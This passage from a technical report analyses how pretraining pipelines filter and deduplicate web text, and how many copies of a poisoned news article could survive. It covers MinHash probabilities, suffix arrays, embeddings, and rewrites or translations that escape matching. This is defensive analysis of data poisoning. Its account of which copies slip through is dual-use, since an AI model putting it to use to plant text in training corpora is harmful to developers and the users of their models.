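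Extra copies also make it more likely that at least one passes the filters. If each captured copy of an article has a one-in-three chance of passing, and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one of three copies passes is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%. If the filters responded only to the wording that the copies share, all three would pass or fail together and the probability would stay at 33%. The true value lies between these two, because the copies have the same article text but different web addresses and surrounding page content. On average, one copy passes in both cases, so the average can be the same even when the risk that the text enters the corpus at all is very different.

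### How publisher opt-outs change the mix

A publisher can use robots.txt to bar CCBot, Common Crawl's crawler, from its whole site. The rule covers only that site, so a licensed reprint or a scraper's copy elsewhere remains available. It also doesn't remove pages from earlier snapshots.

Reputable news sites use robots.txt to block AI crawlers much more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared 3,369 reputable news sites with 710 misinformation sites, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Among sites with a robots.txt file, 60.0% of the reputable ones barred at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. Between September 2023 and May 2025, the share barring CCBot rose from 4.8% to 48.3% for reputable sites and from 1.0% to 3.1% for misinformation sites.

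These rules overstate the gap somewhat, because a server can also block a crawler that its robots.txt doesn't mention. When the researchers requested home pages under the name of Anthropic's crawler ClaudeBot, about a quarter of the sites in each group blocked the requests. When they used the name of another Anthropic crawler, 18.0% of the reputable sites and 10.2% of the misinformation sites blocked them. The researchers did not run this test for CCBot.

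An attacker has no reason to block crawlers. If a newspaper that blocks CCBot reprints a poisoned article, that copy stays out of the corpus, which lowers the multiplier. But the block also keeps out the newspaper's own reporting, including anything that contradicts the article.

State media show the effect on an actual corpus. For *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) collected 118 million articles by state-owned or state-influenced outlets from FineWeb and its multilingual counterpart. They used an existing database to separate outlets whose content is controlled by governments from those with editorial independence, such as the BBC. In the English data, the controlled outlets' share of state media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025.

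State media made up only 0.2–0.6% of English pages throughout, with a share of 0.36% in 2013 and 0.19% in 2025. By these figures, controlled outlets rose from about 0.14% of all English pages to 0.18%, while independent state outlets fell from about 0.22% to 0.01%. Government-controlled text therefore gained little weight in the corpus, but independent state broadcasters almost disappeared from it.

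The share of controlled pages rose in two stages. In 2016 the number of controlled pages more than doubled while the number of independent pages held steady. The later rise came mainly from a several-fold drop in independent pages, which Li, Haider and colleagues attribute to publishers opting out of crawling.

The robots.txt data fit this explanation for the start of the later rise. The share of reputable sites that barred CCBot jumped from 5% to 33% between September 2023 and January 2024, and the controlled share of state media pages rose from 70% in the last snapshot of 2023 to 81% in the first of 2024. The data fit less well afterwards, because the controlled share climbed from 82% in December 2024 to 93% in mid-2025 while the share of reputable sites barring CCBot hardly changed. Decisions by a few large broadcasters could explain this, since outlets in Australia, Britain and Canada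 alone supplied 18 million of the English pages, all classed as independent.

The size of the rise also depends on the labels, because the researchers applied the 2025 classification to every year. In 2025, the database moved the US Agency for Global Media, the parent of Voice of America, from independent to controlled. With the 2022 labels, the controlled share still rises from 33% to 82%.

State media account for a much larger share of the text in some smaller languages. They supplied 17.8% of all Uyghur pages in the multilingual corpus, 8.3% of Turkmen pages and 7.8% of Belarusian pages, and most of those came from controlled outlets. Because there is so little other text in these languages, each additional copy of a government's article makes up a larger share of what a model can learn from.

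## How deduplication finds copies, and which copies it misses

Deduplication can still remove copies that pass the filters. Most developers run it in several passes. The early passes take little compute and remove only exact matches, while later ones take more and can also remove copies with some changes in wording. The number of copies of a poisoned text that remain depends on how much the copies differ and which passes the developers use.

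### Web addresses and whole documents

Matching by address takes the least computation. The program puts each web address into a standard form, for example by making it lower case, and keeps one page per address. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, tried this on text that they had already deduplicated within each snapshot, and it removed 71.5% of the remaining tokens. Address matching is good at removing repeated crawls of the same page, but it can't find a reprint or a mirror, because each has its own address. It also treats a corrected article as a duplicate of the uncorrected one if both have the same address, and may keep either.

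A program can instead compare the text itself by hashing it. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short number, which is always the same for identical texts and almost always different for different ones. The program hashes each document, checks the result against the hashes it has stored, and drops the document if it finds a match. This takes one pass through the corpus. *The Nordic Pile* (2023) used this method mainly to leave less work for slower ones, and in the *Olmo 3* pipeline it removed about two-thirds of the filtered web documents.

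Changing a single character changes a document's hash, so hashing whole documents misses a mirrored copy that has its own menu. Hashing only part of the document doesn't solve the problem. RealNews, a collection of news articles from Common Crawl, was deduplicated by hashing the first 100 characters of each article. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from another news collection of two copies that are identical except that one opens with "MINEOLA, N.Y." and the other with "(AP)". The RealNews method would have kept both because their openings have different hashes.

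### Paragraphs and Bloom filters

Comparing paragraphs finds copies that share only part of a page, but the program must keep track of far more paragraphs than documents. A Bloom filter saves memory by storing a long row of bits, all 0 at first, in place of the paragraphs or their hashes. To add a paragraph, the program runs several hash functions on it, each of which picks a position in the row, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. To check a paragraph, it runs the same hash functions and looks at the bits they pick. If any of them is 0, the paragraph has not been added before. If all of them are 1, it is probably a repeat, although other paragraphs may have set the same bits by chance.

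For n paragraphs and a false-positive rate of p, the filter needs this many bits:

m = −n × ln(p) / (ln 2)²

At one false positive in 100,000, this comes to about 24 bits per paragraph, or 3 GB for a billion paragraphs.

The Dolma pipeline deletes any paragraph that the filter flags as a repeat, so a copy with one edited paragraph keeps that paragraph and loses the others. *DataComp-LM* (2024) uses a more tolerant version that looks up short word sequences and deletes a paragraph, or a whole document, if too many of its sequences are repeats. The filter holds sequences from the whole corpus, so an article whose sentences all appear elsewhere in the corpus can count as a duplicate even if no other single page contains them all.

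*LSHBloom* (Khan, Underwood and colleagues, 2024) compared these methods on collections of 50,000 scientific papers. The duplicates were papers whose text came from a different extraction program or broke off early. Dolma's paragraph matching found less than 40% of them. The methods based on word sequences found the most, but they also flagged more papers that had no duplicate. Paragraph matching probably finds a larger share of copies on the web, because errors in reading PDFs can alter nearly every paragraph, while a web reprint may leave most of them intact.

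The DataComp-LM method took almost three hours on these 50,000 papers. Khan and colleagues ran all the methods in Python for a fair comparison, and faster code would shorten that time.

### Repeated passages and suffix arrays

A suffix array finds long passages that occur more than once, wherever they begin. Lee and colleagues joined all the documents into one sequence and sorted every suffix, meaning the text from each position to the end. The suffixes of "banana" sort as "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana". Suffixes that begin with the same passage end up next to each other, as "ana" and "anana" do here, so the program only has to compare neighbours.

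When two documents shared the same passage of at least 50 tokens, Lee and colleagues removed it from one of them. They had found no false matches when they inspected passages of 25 tokens, and doubled that length to be safe. Sorting the 350 GB of text in C4 took just under 12 hours on a machine with 96 processor cores and 768 GB of memory, and produced a 1.5 TB array. Finding the duplicates then took less than an hour.

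This method removes the shared article from a reprint and leaves the site text around it. It misses a copy whose wording changes often enough to break up every long match. In C4, 23% of the documents that MinHash (described below) removed as near-duplicates had no 50-token match. Lee and colleagues warn that removing matched passages may also delete an attribution and leave the attributed content, because attributions often repeat across documents.

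The Olmo 3 team deleted repeated passages of 500 bytes or more but always kept at least one occurrence. It also deleted short stretches of text between two repeated passages, so a small edit in the middle of a copied article may disappear with the text on either side.

### SimHash and the ROOTS corpus

SimHash gives similar documents similar fingerprints. The program hashes each short sequence of text in the document into a row of bits, then sets each bit of the fingerprint to the most common value at that position across all the rows. Two documents count as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in only a few bits.

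Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues (2023), in *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus*, used SimHash to find near-duplicates in web text for the multilingual language model BLOOM. They computed each document's fingerprint from sequences of six units and counted two documents as near-duplicates if their fingerprints differed by at most four bits. This marked an average of about 0.7% of documents in each language, but the team found false matches among long documents. SimHash mostly ignores the order of the text, and long documents share more common phrases, so their fingerprints tend to be similar.

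The team therefore stopped using SimHash to remove documents longer than 6,000 characters and instead searched them for long repeated passages with a suffix array. This search marked an average of 21.7% of the data, measured in bytes, as duplicated. SimHash was still the test for a typical news article of a few thousand characters.

Developers still use SimHash because it needs little memory. *Institutional Books* (2026) applies it to about 1.4 billion paragraphs from scanned books, using 128-bit fingerprints and counting two paragraphs as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most five bits. The program cuts each fingerprint into six pieces. Five differing bits can affect at most five pieces, so duplicates must match in at least one piece, and the program compares only paragraphs that do. The search fits in 48 GB of memory.

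### MinHash with locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash is the most common method for finding near-duplicates in pretraining data. It estimates how much wording two documents share. FineWeb's version works as follows:

1. The program breaks each document into shingles, which are overlapping sequences of five words. A document of 750 words has 746 shingles.
2. It applies a hash function to every shingle and keeps the smallest result. It repeats this with 112 different hash functions, and the 112 smallest values make up the document's signature.
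3. It divides the signature into 14 bands of 8 values.
4. It links two documents if all 8 values match in at least one band.
5. It groups documents that are linked directly or through others, and keeps one at random from each group.

The measure of similarity behind this is the Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct shingles in both documents divided by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

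The sentence about the Arden bridge shows how sensitive similarity is to small edits in a short text. The original has 11 shingles and the near-duplicate has 12. They share 6 of 17 distinct shingles, so their similarity is only 0.35. Just deleting the word "on" removed five of the original's shingles. In a long article, the same edit would barely change the similarity.

Signatures work because a hash function puts the shingles in an effectively random order. Each distinct shingle across the two documents is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the documents' smallest values match only if the shingle with the smallest hash is in both. The probability of a match is therefore the Jaccard similarity, s.

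Comparing every pair of signatures in a corpus of billions would take too long. The bands solve this problem, because the program can sort documents by the contents of each band and link those that land together. This is locality-sensitive hashing. With r values in a band, the probability that a given band matches is sʳ. With b bands, the probability that at least one matches is

P = 1 − (1 − sʳ)ᵇ

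More values per band make accidental matches rarer, and more bands give true copies more chances to match. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* describes a version with 450 bands of 20 values, which requires 9,000 hash functions. The formula gives these probabilities for the two settings:

| Similarity of the pair | FineWeb: 14 bands of 8 | RefinedWeb: 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 0.04% |
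| 0.6 | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.665 | 42% | 12% |
| 0.7 | 56% | 30% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.85 | 98.8% | over 99.99% |
| 0.9 | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

RefinedWeb's setting separates similar documents from dissimilar ones more sharply. Penedo and colleagues accepted a more gradual change because their setting needs far less computation. Neither has a strict cutoff, so a developer who reports a threshold of 0.75 or 0.8 may still keep both documents in some pairs above it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a corpus of old Polish texts, has a threshold of 0.8 but uses only 8 bands of 8 values, a setting that would miss about 23% of pairs at exactly that similarity.

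### A reprint on two sites

Suppose two sites publish the same 600-word article. After text extraction, each page also has 150 words of its own site text, such as menus and links to other stories. The article provides 596 shingles that both pages share. Each page has 746 shingles in all, so the similarity is

s = 596 / (746 + 746 − 596) = 596 / 896 ≈ 0.665

FineWeb's settings link the two pages with probability

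P = 1 − (1 − 0.665⁸)¹⁴ ≈ 0.42

More than half of such pairs would therefore remain in the corpus as two documents, even though the article is identical, word for word.

The probability of catching a copy depends heavily on the article's length and on how well the extraction program removes the site text. With the same amount of site text, it is about 5% for a 300-word article and 97% for a 1,500-word one. FineWeb's settings would catch virtually all pairs with the 95% overlap typical of the larger groups that Metales and colleagues found, but that search could not show how many web reprints overlap by less than about 60%.

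Many developers check the matches before deleting anything. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a corpus of Somali text, treats two pages as duplicates only if their exact Jaccard similarity on three-word shingles is at least 0.8. The two pages in the example have a similarity of 0.67 on that measure, so both would always remain. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) uses FineWeb's 14 bands of 8 but builds shingles from five characters instead of five words, and also requires an estimated similarity above 0.8. These checks prevent distinct documents from being deleted, but they also leave more copies in the data.

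Lee and colleagues added a second check based on edit distance, the number of tokens one must insert, delete or replace to turn one document into the other. They divided this by the length of the longer document and subtracted the result from 1 to get a similarity. Counting words as tokens, the two pages in the example have a similarity of about 0.8 if the site text is in the same place on both. If the site text comes before the article on one page and after it on the other, the similarity falls to about 0.6, while Jaccard similarity hardly changes.

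The most recent pipeline described here, from the *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), combines several of these methods. The developers first remove exact copies by hashing, then use MinHash to find possible matches and edit distance to check them. They keep the document in each matching pair that comes from the source they rank higher or is of better quality. They chose settings that find more duplicates, accepting that some distinct documents will be lost.

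### Many copies of one article

If copies A and B of an article both match copy C, FineWeb's program puts all three in one group and keeps only one, even if it didn't match A and B directly. Extra copies make each copy more likely to match at least one other.

For the 600-word article with 150 words of different site text on every page, a given copy has a 42% chance of matching at least one other with two copies, 61% with three, 77% with five and 87% with ten. These figures account for the matches not being independent, because all the copies share the same article.

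The probability that a copy matches at least one other levels off at 92% as the number of copies grows. About 20% of each page's shingles come from its site's own text, and a band can match another copy only if all 8 of its values come from the article. That happens in about 17% of bands (0.8⁸), so 92% of copies have at least one such band among their 14, and the other 8% match no other copy.

On average, two such copies leave 1.6 documents in the corpus, and ten leave a little over two. A hundred leave about nine: eight that matched nothing and one kept from the rest. In this example, deduplication removes most of the copies when there are many, but the number left still grows with the number made. If the developers also require a similarity of at least 0.8, none of the copies match and all hundred remain.

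Grouping can also join documents that are not copies of each other, because A may resemble B and B may resemble C while A and C have little in common. When Silcock and colleagues used hashing to group ten million newspaper articles, the groups averaged 11.6 articles, compared with about 6 under a more accurate method. This suggests that false matches had merged separate stories. In the web text for *K2-V2* (2025), the largest groups mostly contained standard text such as disclaimers and terms and conditions. Removing those does little harm, but the same kind of grouping could delete a distinct news report.

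### Tools for larger corpora

Limited compute affects which documents a pipeline compares. The Olmo 3 team ran MinHash with a new tool, Duplodocus, after splitting the corpus into 32 parts, and the tool compared documents only within the same part. If the team had assigned documents at random, two copies would have been in the same part only about 3% of the time, and a group of ten copies would have lost only one or two. MinHash deduplication removed 23% of the documents, so either many groups of copies were very large or the assignment tended to keep similar documents together.

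The K2-V2 developers instead searched for near-duplicates across all 99 of their snapshots at once, after a Bloom filter had removed the exact copies. Several recent tools make such searches cheaper:

- Khan and colleagues replaced the stored bands with one Bloom filter for each band. Their tool processed 39 million academic papers in 3 hours with 11 GB of disk space, compared with 37 hours and over 200 GB for ordinary MinHash, and was about as accurate. A Bloom filter can't identify which earlier document matched, so this approach suits a pipeline that keeps the first copy to arrive.
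- Son, Kim and Lee (2025), in *SEDD*, moved the work to graphics processors and deduplicated 1.2 trillion tokens in three hours on 32 of them. Some older tools compare each document in a set of possible matches only with the first one. SEDD compares every pair in the set, which should miss fewer copies.
- *FOLD* (2026) is for corpora that keep growing. It maintains an index of the documents already accepted and compares each new one with a limited number of close neighbours.

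Datatrove, the open-source library behind FineWeb, is also still in use. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026) used Datatrove's MinHash program to deduplicate a corpus of European Portuguese.

These tools can search more documents for the same money, and some check more pairs. But they all measure shared wording, so they still miss copies that have too little of it.

### Excerpts, rewrites and translations

A page can contain a large part of an article and still have a low Jaccard similarity to it. Suppose 24% of a 600-word article is copied from another of the same length, the typical share in Cagé and colleagues' French news data. The similarity is then about 0.13, and deduplication with FineWeb's settings would find the match about once in 700,000 cases. A suffix array would find it easily if the outlet had not changed the wording.

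*Wieszcz-XIX* shows how much partial copying MinHash can miss. MinHash removed only 418 of 298,102 documents. The developers then took a test sample of 2,944 documents and found that about 6% of them had at least half their text in the rest of the corpus.

Editing spreads changes through the whole text. At a similarity of 0.23, the average for reprints in the old newspapers Silcock and colleagues studied, FineWeb's settings would match about one pair in 9,000. Almost a third of these reprint pairs had no sequence of 15 words in common, so searching for long shared passages would have missed many of them too. Copies of web text should be easier to match because they have no scanning errors. Silcock and colleagues also note that modern news aggregators often make small edits before publishing a story.

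A thorough rewrite shares even less text with the original. The machine-rewritten articles in Metales and colleagues' test kept about 5% of the five-word sequences, and at a Jaccard similarity of 0.05 the probability of a match is about one in two billion. Lowering the threshold would not be practical, because unrelated articles on the same subject can share that many stock phrases.

An English article and its German translation share almost no wording except names, numbers and untranslated quotations. *The Nordic Pile* searched each language separately for duplicates, on the assumption that MinHash would rarely match documents in different languages. Two English translations of the same foreign article can also differ enough that deduplication misses them.

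### Comparing meaning with embeddings

To find rewrites, a program has to compare what the documents mean. A neural network can turn each text into an embedding, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Programs usually compare embeddings by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction.

The best-known method of this kind for training data is SemDeDup, published in 2023. *ManufactuBERT* (2025) describes using it on FineWeb text about manufacturing, after MinHash had removed near-duplicates. A small model computed an embedding for each document, and a clustering program grouped the embeddings. SemDeDup then compared every pair within each group and removed documents that were too similar to another. MinHash and SemDeDup together removed about 80% of the documents, but that total doesn't show how many were rewrites.

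The strongest evidence that embeddings find more copies comes from Silcock and colleagues, who trained a model on pairs of newspaper articles and tested how well it grouped reprints. On a scale where 100 is perfect and random grouping scores about 0, the model scored 91.5 and MinHash scored 73.7. A similar model without this training scored 70, so embeddings do better only when the model has learned which differences to ignore.

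Silcock and colleagues also ran their trained model on RealNews. It placed 902,019 articles in groups of duplicates, while MinHash placed only 81,994. Part of this gap is due to strict MinHash settings (ten-word sequences and a threshold of 0.8). The researchers checked 50 of the groups that only their model had found, and 20% were false positives. These tests mostly involved edited reprints, so they do not show how well the model would detect copies that a language model had fully rewritten.

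The model needed 8.6 hours on one graphics processor to compute embeddings for ten million articles. At that rate, the 12.8 billion web documents that remained in the Olmo 3 pipeline after exact deduplication would take about 11,000 hours, which a large developer could afford. Comparing every pair of articles took three hours for ten million, but that time grows with the square of the number of documents, so the whole collection would take about five million hours, which would be too expensive. SemDeDup avoids this by comparing documents only within groups, so it misses pairs of rewrites that land in different groups. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reduces a similar problem in a collection of mathematical statements by searching overlapping portions of the data.

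Choosing the threshold is also difficult. *Pythagoras-Prover* uses a cosine similarity of 0.75, chosen by testing how many distinct problems would be lost and how many duplicates would remain. *DecomposeRL* (2026) uses cosine similarity because MinHash had missed paraphrases, and sets the threshold at 0.70 for short factual claims. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found that, for programming problems, the chance of a true semantic duplicate rose with cosine similarity, and suggested a cutoff between 0.5 and 0.6. These thresholds come from different models and kinds of text, so none is a safe default for news.

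A threshold low enough to catch rewrites will also catch articles that say something different about the same event. Silcock and colleagues' false matches included updated stories and separate articles that shared a quotation. A false report and an article that debunks it name the same people and repeat the same claim, so their embeddings may well be close. If the program treats them as duplicates, it keeps only one, which may be the false report.

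## How much duplication has been measured in training corpora

Published duplication rates for training corpora run from zero to 78%. Much of that range comes from differences in method. Some researchers count documents, while others count tokens or bytes. Some look only for exact copies, while others include near-duplicates or repeated passages. The rate also depends on whether they measure raw crawl data or a corpus that its developers have already cleaned, because the only duplicates left in a cleaned corpus are those the cleaning missed.

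*LLM360 K2* (2025), a report on an openly documented language model, lists three causes of repeated text: boilerplate that may appear millions of times, well-regarded articles that people repost on other sites, and pages that Common Crawl captures again later. Only the second is syndication or mirroring, and none of the rates below separates it from the other two.

### Near-duplicates and repeated passages in four datasets

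In 2021, Lee and colleagues measured duplication in C4 (general web pages), RealNews (news articles), the One Billion Word benchmark (single sentences of news commentary) and Wiki-40B (Wikipedia articles). They counted the documents that had a near-duplicate and, separately, the tokens in passages of at least 50 tokens that occurred more than once.

Near-duplicates made up 3.04% of C4's documents and 13.63% of RealNews's. Repeated passages made up a larger share, 7.18% of C4's tokens and 19.4% of RealNews's. In the One Billion Word benchmark, near-duplicates made up 4.86% of sentences, but repeated passages made up only 0.76% of tokens, because 90% of its sentences are shorter than 50 tokens, the minimum length for a repeated passage. The paper's tables differ slightly for C4, since the table of dataset sizes has 3.9% fewer documents after near-duplicates are removed, not 3.04%.

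The most repeated passages in C4 were commercial filler. One 61-word sentence about wedding designs occurred 61,036 times, and a notice about downloading wallpaper images occurred 40,340 times. C4's developers had already removed repeated paragraphs, but that step misses a passage when the rest of its paragraph varies.

To test how the repetition affected a model, the team trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters, each on a different version of C4: the original, one without near-duplicates and one without repeated passages. Each model then generated 100,000 texts with no prompt. After one pass through the data, 1.93% of the first model's tokens belonged to passages of 50 tokens or more that matched the training data word for word. The figures for the other two were 0.19% and 0.14%, or 10 and 14 times lower. After a second pass, they were about 6 and 9 times lower than the first model's.

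This copying came mostly from repeated text. When the team prompted the original model with the opening of a training document that had duplicates, 35.9% of the output was verbatim, compared with 0.42% for documents without duplicates. Training on data with near-duplicates removed cut the first figure to 3.3% and left the second unchanged. The models trained on deduplicated data also predicted other text about as well as the original model or slightly better, so developers have a reason to deduplicate even if they are not worried about poisoning.

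### Why the news corpus repeats more

RealNews had more than four times C4's share of near-duplicates, partly because news outlets republish each other's articles. In both news datasets, Lee and colleagues often found the same article on several sites with slightly different formatting. The near-duplicates in C4 were more often computer-generated pages that differed only in a name, product or date, such as flight offers for different pairs of cities.

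Some publishers also duplicate their own articles. The RealNews sites with the highest shares of near-duplicates include what appear to be mobile and test addresses of *New York* magazine and the film site Screen Rant. These addresses have 15 to 70 pages each. The list also includes many content aggregators. On one product review site, 92% of 73,403 pages were near-duplicates.

The two corpora had also been deduplicated differently. C4's developers had compared every paragraph, while RealNews's had compared only the openings of articles. This must account for some of the fourfold difference, but readers can't tell from the paper how much.

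The share of test documents with a near-duplicate in the training data is the best guide to how likely a single article is to have a copy. This share was 14.35% in RealNews and 4.60% in C4, so about one news article in seven still had a close copy after the first round of cleaning. Metales and colleagues found a slightly higher rate, 18.9%, in their sample of CC-News, where they accepted looser matches and searched only part of the collection.

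### Exact copies in larger corpora

In *What's In My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) searched ten corpora for documents with identical text. In RedPajama, an open corpus for reproducing Meta's Llama model, 49% of documents had at least one exact duplicate. That figure includes the one copy in each group that deduplication would keep, so by the paper's counts, removing the extra copies would shrink RedPajama by only 26%.

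In The Pile, a corpus of web text, books, papers and code, 66% of documents had an exact duplicate, but only 35% were extra copies. Many of these copies were there because the developers deliberately included some sources more than once. In the English part of OSCAR, a collection of web text, the two figures were closer, at 38% and 34%, because its groups of identical documents were larger, averaging about eight documents compared with two in RedPajama and The Pile.

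Only 1.4% of the OSCAR documents shared a web address with another document, so most of the identical texts came from different pages. The most common texts were site notices, including 1.79 million copies of a message telling forum visitors to register, 990,000 copies of a request to turn on JavaScript, and 854,000 copies of a cookie notice. Elazar and colleagues do not report how many of the duplicates were articles, so the duplication is not clear evidence of widespread mirroring.

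C4 had no exact duplicates because its developers had removed them. It still had groups of pages made from one template, including pages from a lookup site that differed mainly in the phone number.

### Multilingual and recent corpora

Laurençon and colleagues found 21.7% of bytes in repeated passages, but that figure covers only the web text in ROOTS, which makes up 38% of the corpus. This web text came from an earlier release of OSCAR that no longer contained exact duplicates. The share ranged from 10.6% to 32.3% across languages. It is unclear from the paper whether the percentage refers to all the web text or only to the long documents that the team searched. The code data was more repetitive, with near-duplicates making up almost 32% of it even after identical files were removed.

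The highest duplication rates come from recent corpora that combine many snapshots. Removing exact and near duplicates eliminated 75% of the filtered web documents in the *Olmo 3* pipeline. In CuraWeb, removing exact copies eliminated 78% of the unfiltered documents.

Most of this duplication probably comes from repeated captures of the same pages, since the FineWeb team removed most of the text when it deduplicated by URL alone. The removal rates for Olmo 3 and CuraWeb are therefore a poor measure of how often one site copies another.

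A removal rate also depends on what developers do with a match. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* compares cutting out a repeated passage, leaving it in the document but not training on it, and dropping the whole document if repeated passages make up too much of it. The second option removes nothing from the corpus, but the model learns no more from the repeated passage than if it had been cut.

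*DataComp-LM* calls the notion of a duplicate poorly defined. It distinguishes complete copies, documents that differ only in the header or footer, and documents that contain much original text alongside repeated boilerplate. A mirrored article usually belongs to the second group, but a single rate for repeated tokens combines all three.

### What remains after deduplication

According to *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), heavily deduplicated corpora still contain near-duplicate documents, paraphrased templates and pages with redundant content, but the paper gives no rates. The C4 and RealNews figures partly measure this remaining duplication, since both corpora had already been through some cleaning.

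Shilov and colleagues sampled 2,000 passages of 100 tokens from The Pile, each occurring between 32 and 1,024 times, and searched for near-copies of the same length with a few tokens changed. Almost 15% of the passages had a near-copy with one token changed, and almost 30% had one with up to four changed. For a tenth of the passages, these near-copies outnumbered the exact copies.

Removing exact repeats would shrink such a group but not eliminate it. If a passage has 32 exact copies and 32 altered ones, the altered copies represent at most 16 different versions, because the search covered only passages that occurred at least twice. Removing exact repeats would therefore leave between 2 and 17 of the 64 copies. The sample covers only heavily repeated passages, so the 30% does not apply to ordinary text. The true share for the sampled passages may be higher, because the search missed altered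 versions that occurred only once.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* looks for semantic duplicates of test questions in the data used to train Olmo 3. The researchers computed embeddings for 1% of the pretraining data and all of the data from later training stages, then had a language model judge whether the closest matches to each test question were duplicates. Every question in MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 75.9% of the competition problems from CodeForces. These are lower bounds, because the search covered little of the pretraining data and the judge missed some true duplicates.

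Filters based on wording caught almost none of the duplicates. MinHash with a similarity threshold of 0.8, combined with a search for shared 13-word sequences, removed 0.09% of the CodeForces duplicates and none of the MBPP ones. All the tested methods together removed 10.87% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.57% of the MBPP ones.

However, the study counts a text as a duplicate if it sets the same task or a more general one, or supplies the idea needed to solve the task. Many programmers have independently written a function to flatten a nested list, one of the MBPP exercises, so most of these matches need not be copies. The researchers found no duplicates for MuSR, which sets reasoning problems in long stories. The study confirms that text with the same content gets past these filters, but it can't show how many rewritten copies of a news article remain in a corpus.

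### The rates compared

| Corpus | What the figure counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Near-duplicates left after removal of repeated paragraphs | 3.04% of documents |
| C4 | Repeated passages left after the same removal | 7.18% of tokens |
| RealNews | Near-duplicates left after removal of articles with the same opening | 13.63% of documents |
| RealNews | Repeated passages left after the same removal | 19.4% of tokens |
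| One Billion Word | Near-duplicates; repeated passages | 4.86% of sentences; 0.76% of tokens |
| Wiki-40B | Near-duplicates; repeated passages | 0.39% of documents; 2.76% of tokens |
| OSCAR, English | Exact duplicates, including the copy to be kept | 38% of documents |
| RedPajama | Exact duplicates, including the copy to be kept | 49% of documents |
| The Pile | Exact duplicates, including the copy to be kept | 66% of documents |
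| OSCAR, earlier release, 13 languages | Repeated passages in long documents, after removal of exact duplicates | 21.7% of bytes |
| ROOTS, code | Near-duplicates, after removal of exact duplicates | Almost 32% of the data |
| CuraWeb | Exact duplicates removed before filtering | 78% of documents |
| Olmo 3, web text | Exact and near-duplicates removed after filtering | 75% of documents |
| The Pile | Heavily repeated passages that also have a version with up to 4 of 100 tokens changed | Almost 30% of passages |
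| Olmo 3, all training stages | Test questions with a semantic duplicate | 100% of MBPP; 75.9% of CodeForces |

### Why an average says little about one text

OSCAR's English documents contain about 287 million distinct texts, which occur 1.5 times each on average. But 93% of them occur only once, the other 7% occur about eight times on average, and one occurs 1.79 million times. The overall average is therefore too high for almost every text and far too low for a poisoned article that has spread widely.

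Poisoned text can also be copied more than a randomly chosen document, because an attacker can write it to suit reprinting, pay for a press release or control a network of sites. The relevant figure is therefore how many copies the most copied texts have, which depends on the tail of the distribution of sizes of duplicate groups.

In C4, most groups of near-duplicate documents were pairs, of which there were about 1.8 million. Only 280 groups had more than 5,000 documents, and the largest had 250,933. Keeping one document from each group would remove about 1.8 million documents from the pairs and at least 1.6 million from those 280 groups.

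Even a very large group barely affects the overall duplication rate. The group of 250,933 documents makes up 0.07% of C4, and an article with 1,000 copies would make up less than 0.0003%. Two corpora could therefore have the same reported duplication rate even if one contained 1,000 copies of a poisoned article and the other contained none.

The most duplicated documents in a general web corpus are a poor guide to how far an article can spread, because most of them are templates and site notices. Reprint counts for wire stories in printed newspapers are a better guide. For the web, researchers would need the number of copies of each document, which deduplication programs can record as they run. *LLM360 K2* argues that this count is crucial information for people who use a corpus. They could use it to measure how many copies the most duplicated documents on news sites have, or to check the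 number for a suspicious article.

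## How corpus builders leave copies in or add weight back

Developers do not always remove every duplicate they can find. Some search only within each snapshot, so a page captured in twelve snapshots can stay in the corpus twelve times. Others keep one copy but train the model on it several times, sometimes because it had many duplicates. Some also have a language model write new versions of it.

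### Within each snapshot or across all of them

A developer can deduplicate a whole corpus at once or one part at a time. *SlimPajama-DC* (2023), a study of training data mixtures, calls these global and local deduplication. Local deduplication was more common at the time because it is simpler and needs fewer computing resources. A standard version of MinHash ran out of memory on corpora of about a trillion tokens.

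Local deduplication can't find a copy in another part of the corpus. When the parts are snapshots, this affects both how often the model sees an article and how much the article gains from being on several sites. Suppose an article stays online through 20 snapshots, and each page that carries it has a 20% chance of capture in each snapshot. If every page passes the filters and the program recognises every copy, the expected number of documents left in the corpus is as follows:

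| Deduplication | Original alone | Original and four copies | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 20 | 5 |
| Within each snapshot | 4 | 13.4 | 3.4 |
| Across all snapshots | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When deduplicating within snapshots, the program keeps one document from every snapshot that contains the article. With five pages, the chance that a snapshot contains at least one of them is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%, so about 13 of the 20 snapshots do. The copies add most when the crawler rarely captures the original, and they would add nothing if it had captured the original in all 20 snapshots.

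### The FineWeb experiment

The best-known evidence for deduplicating within each snapshot comes from FineWeb. Penedo and colleagues started with 96 snapshots, which held about 36 trillion tokens after basic filtering. They tried global deduplication first because they expected it to produce the better corpus. They worked from the newest snapshot to the oldest, dropping any document that matched one in a snapshot already processed. This removed up to 90% of the text in the oldest snapshots and left 4 trillion tokens overall.

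The team then trained models with 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens from this corpus and tested them on eight benchmarks of knowledge and everyday reasoning. The models scored little better than those trained on data with no deduplication, and far below those trained on RefinedWeb, an earlier open corpus.

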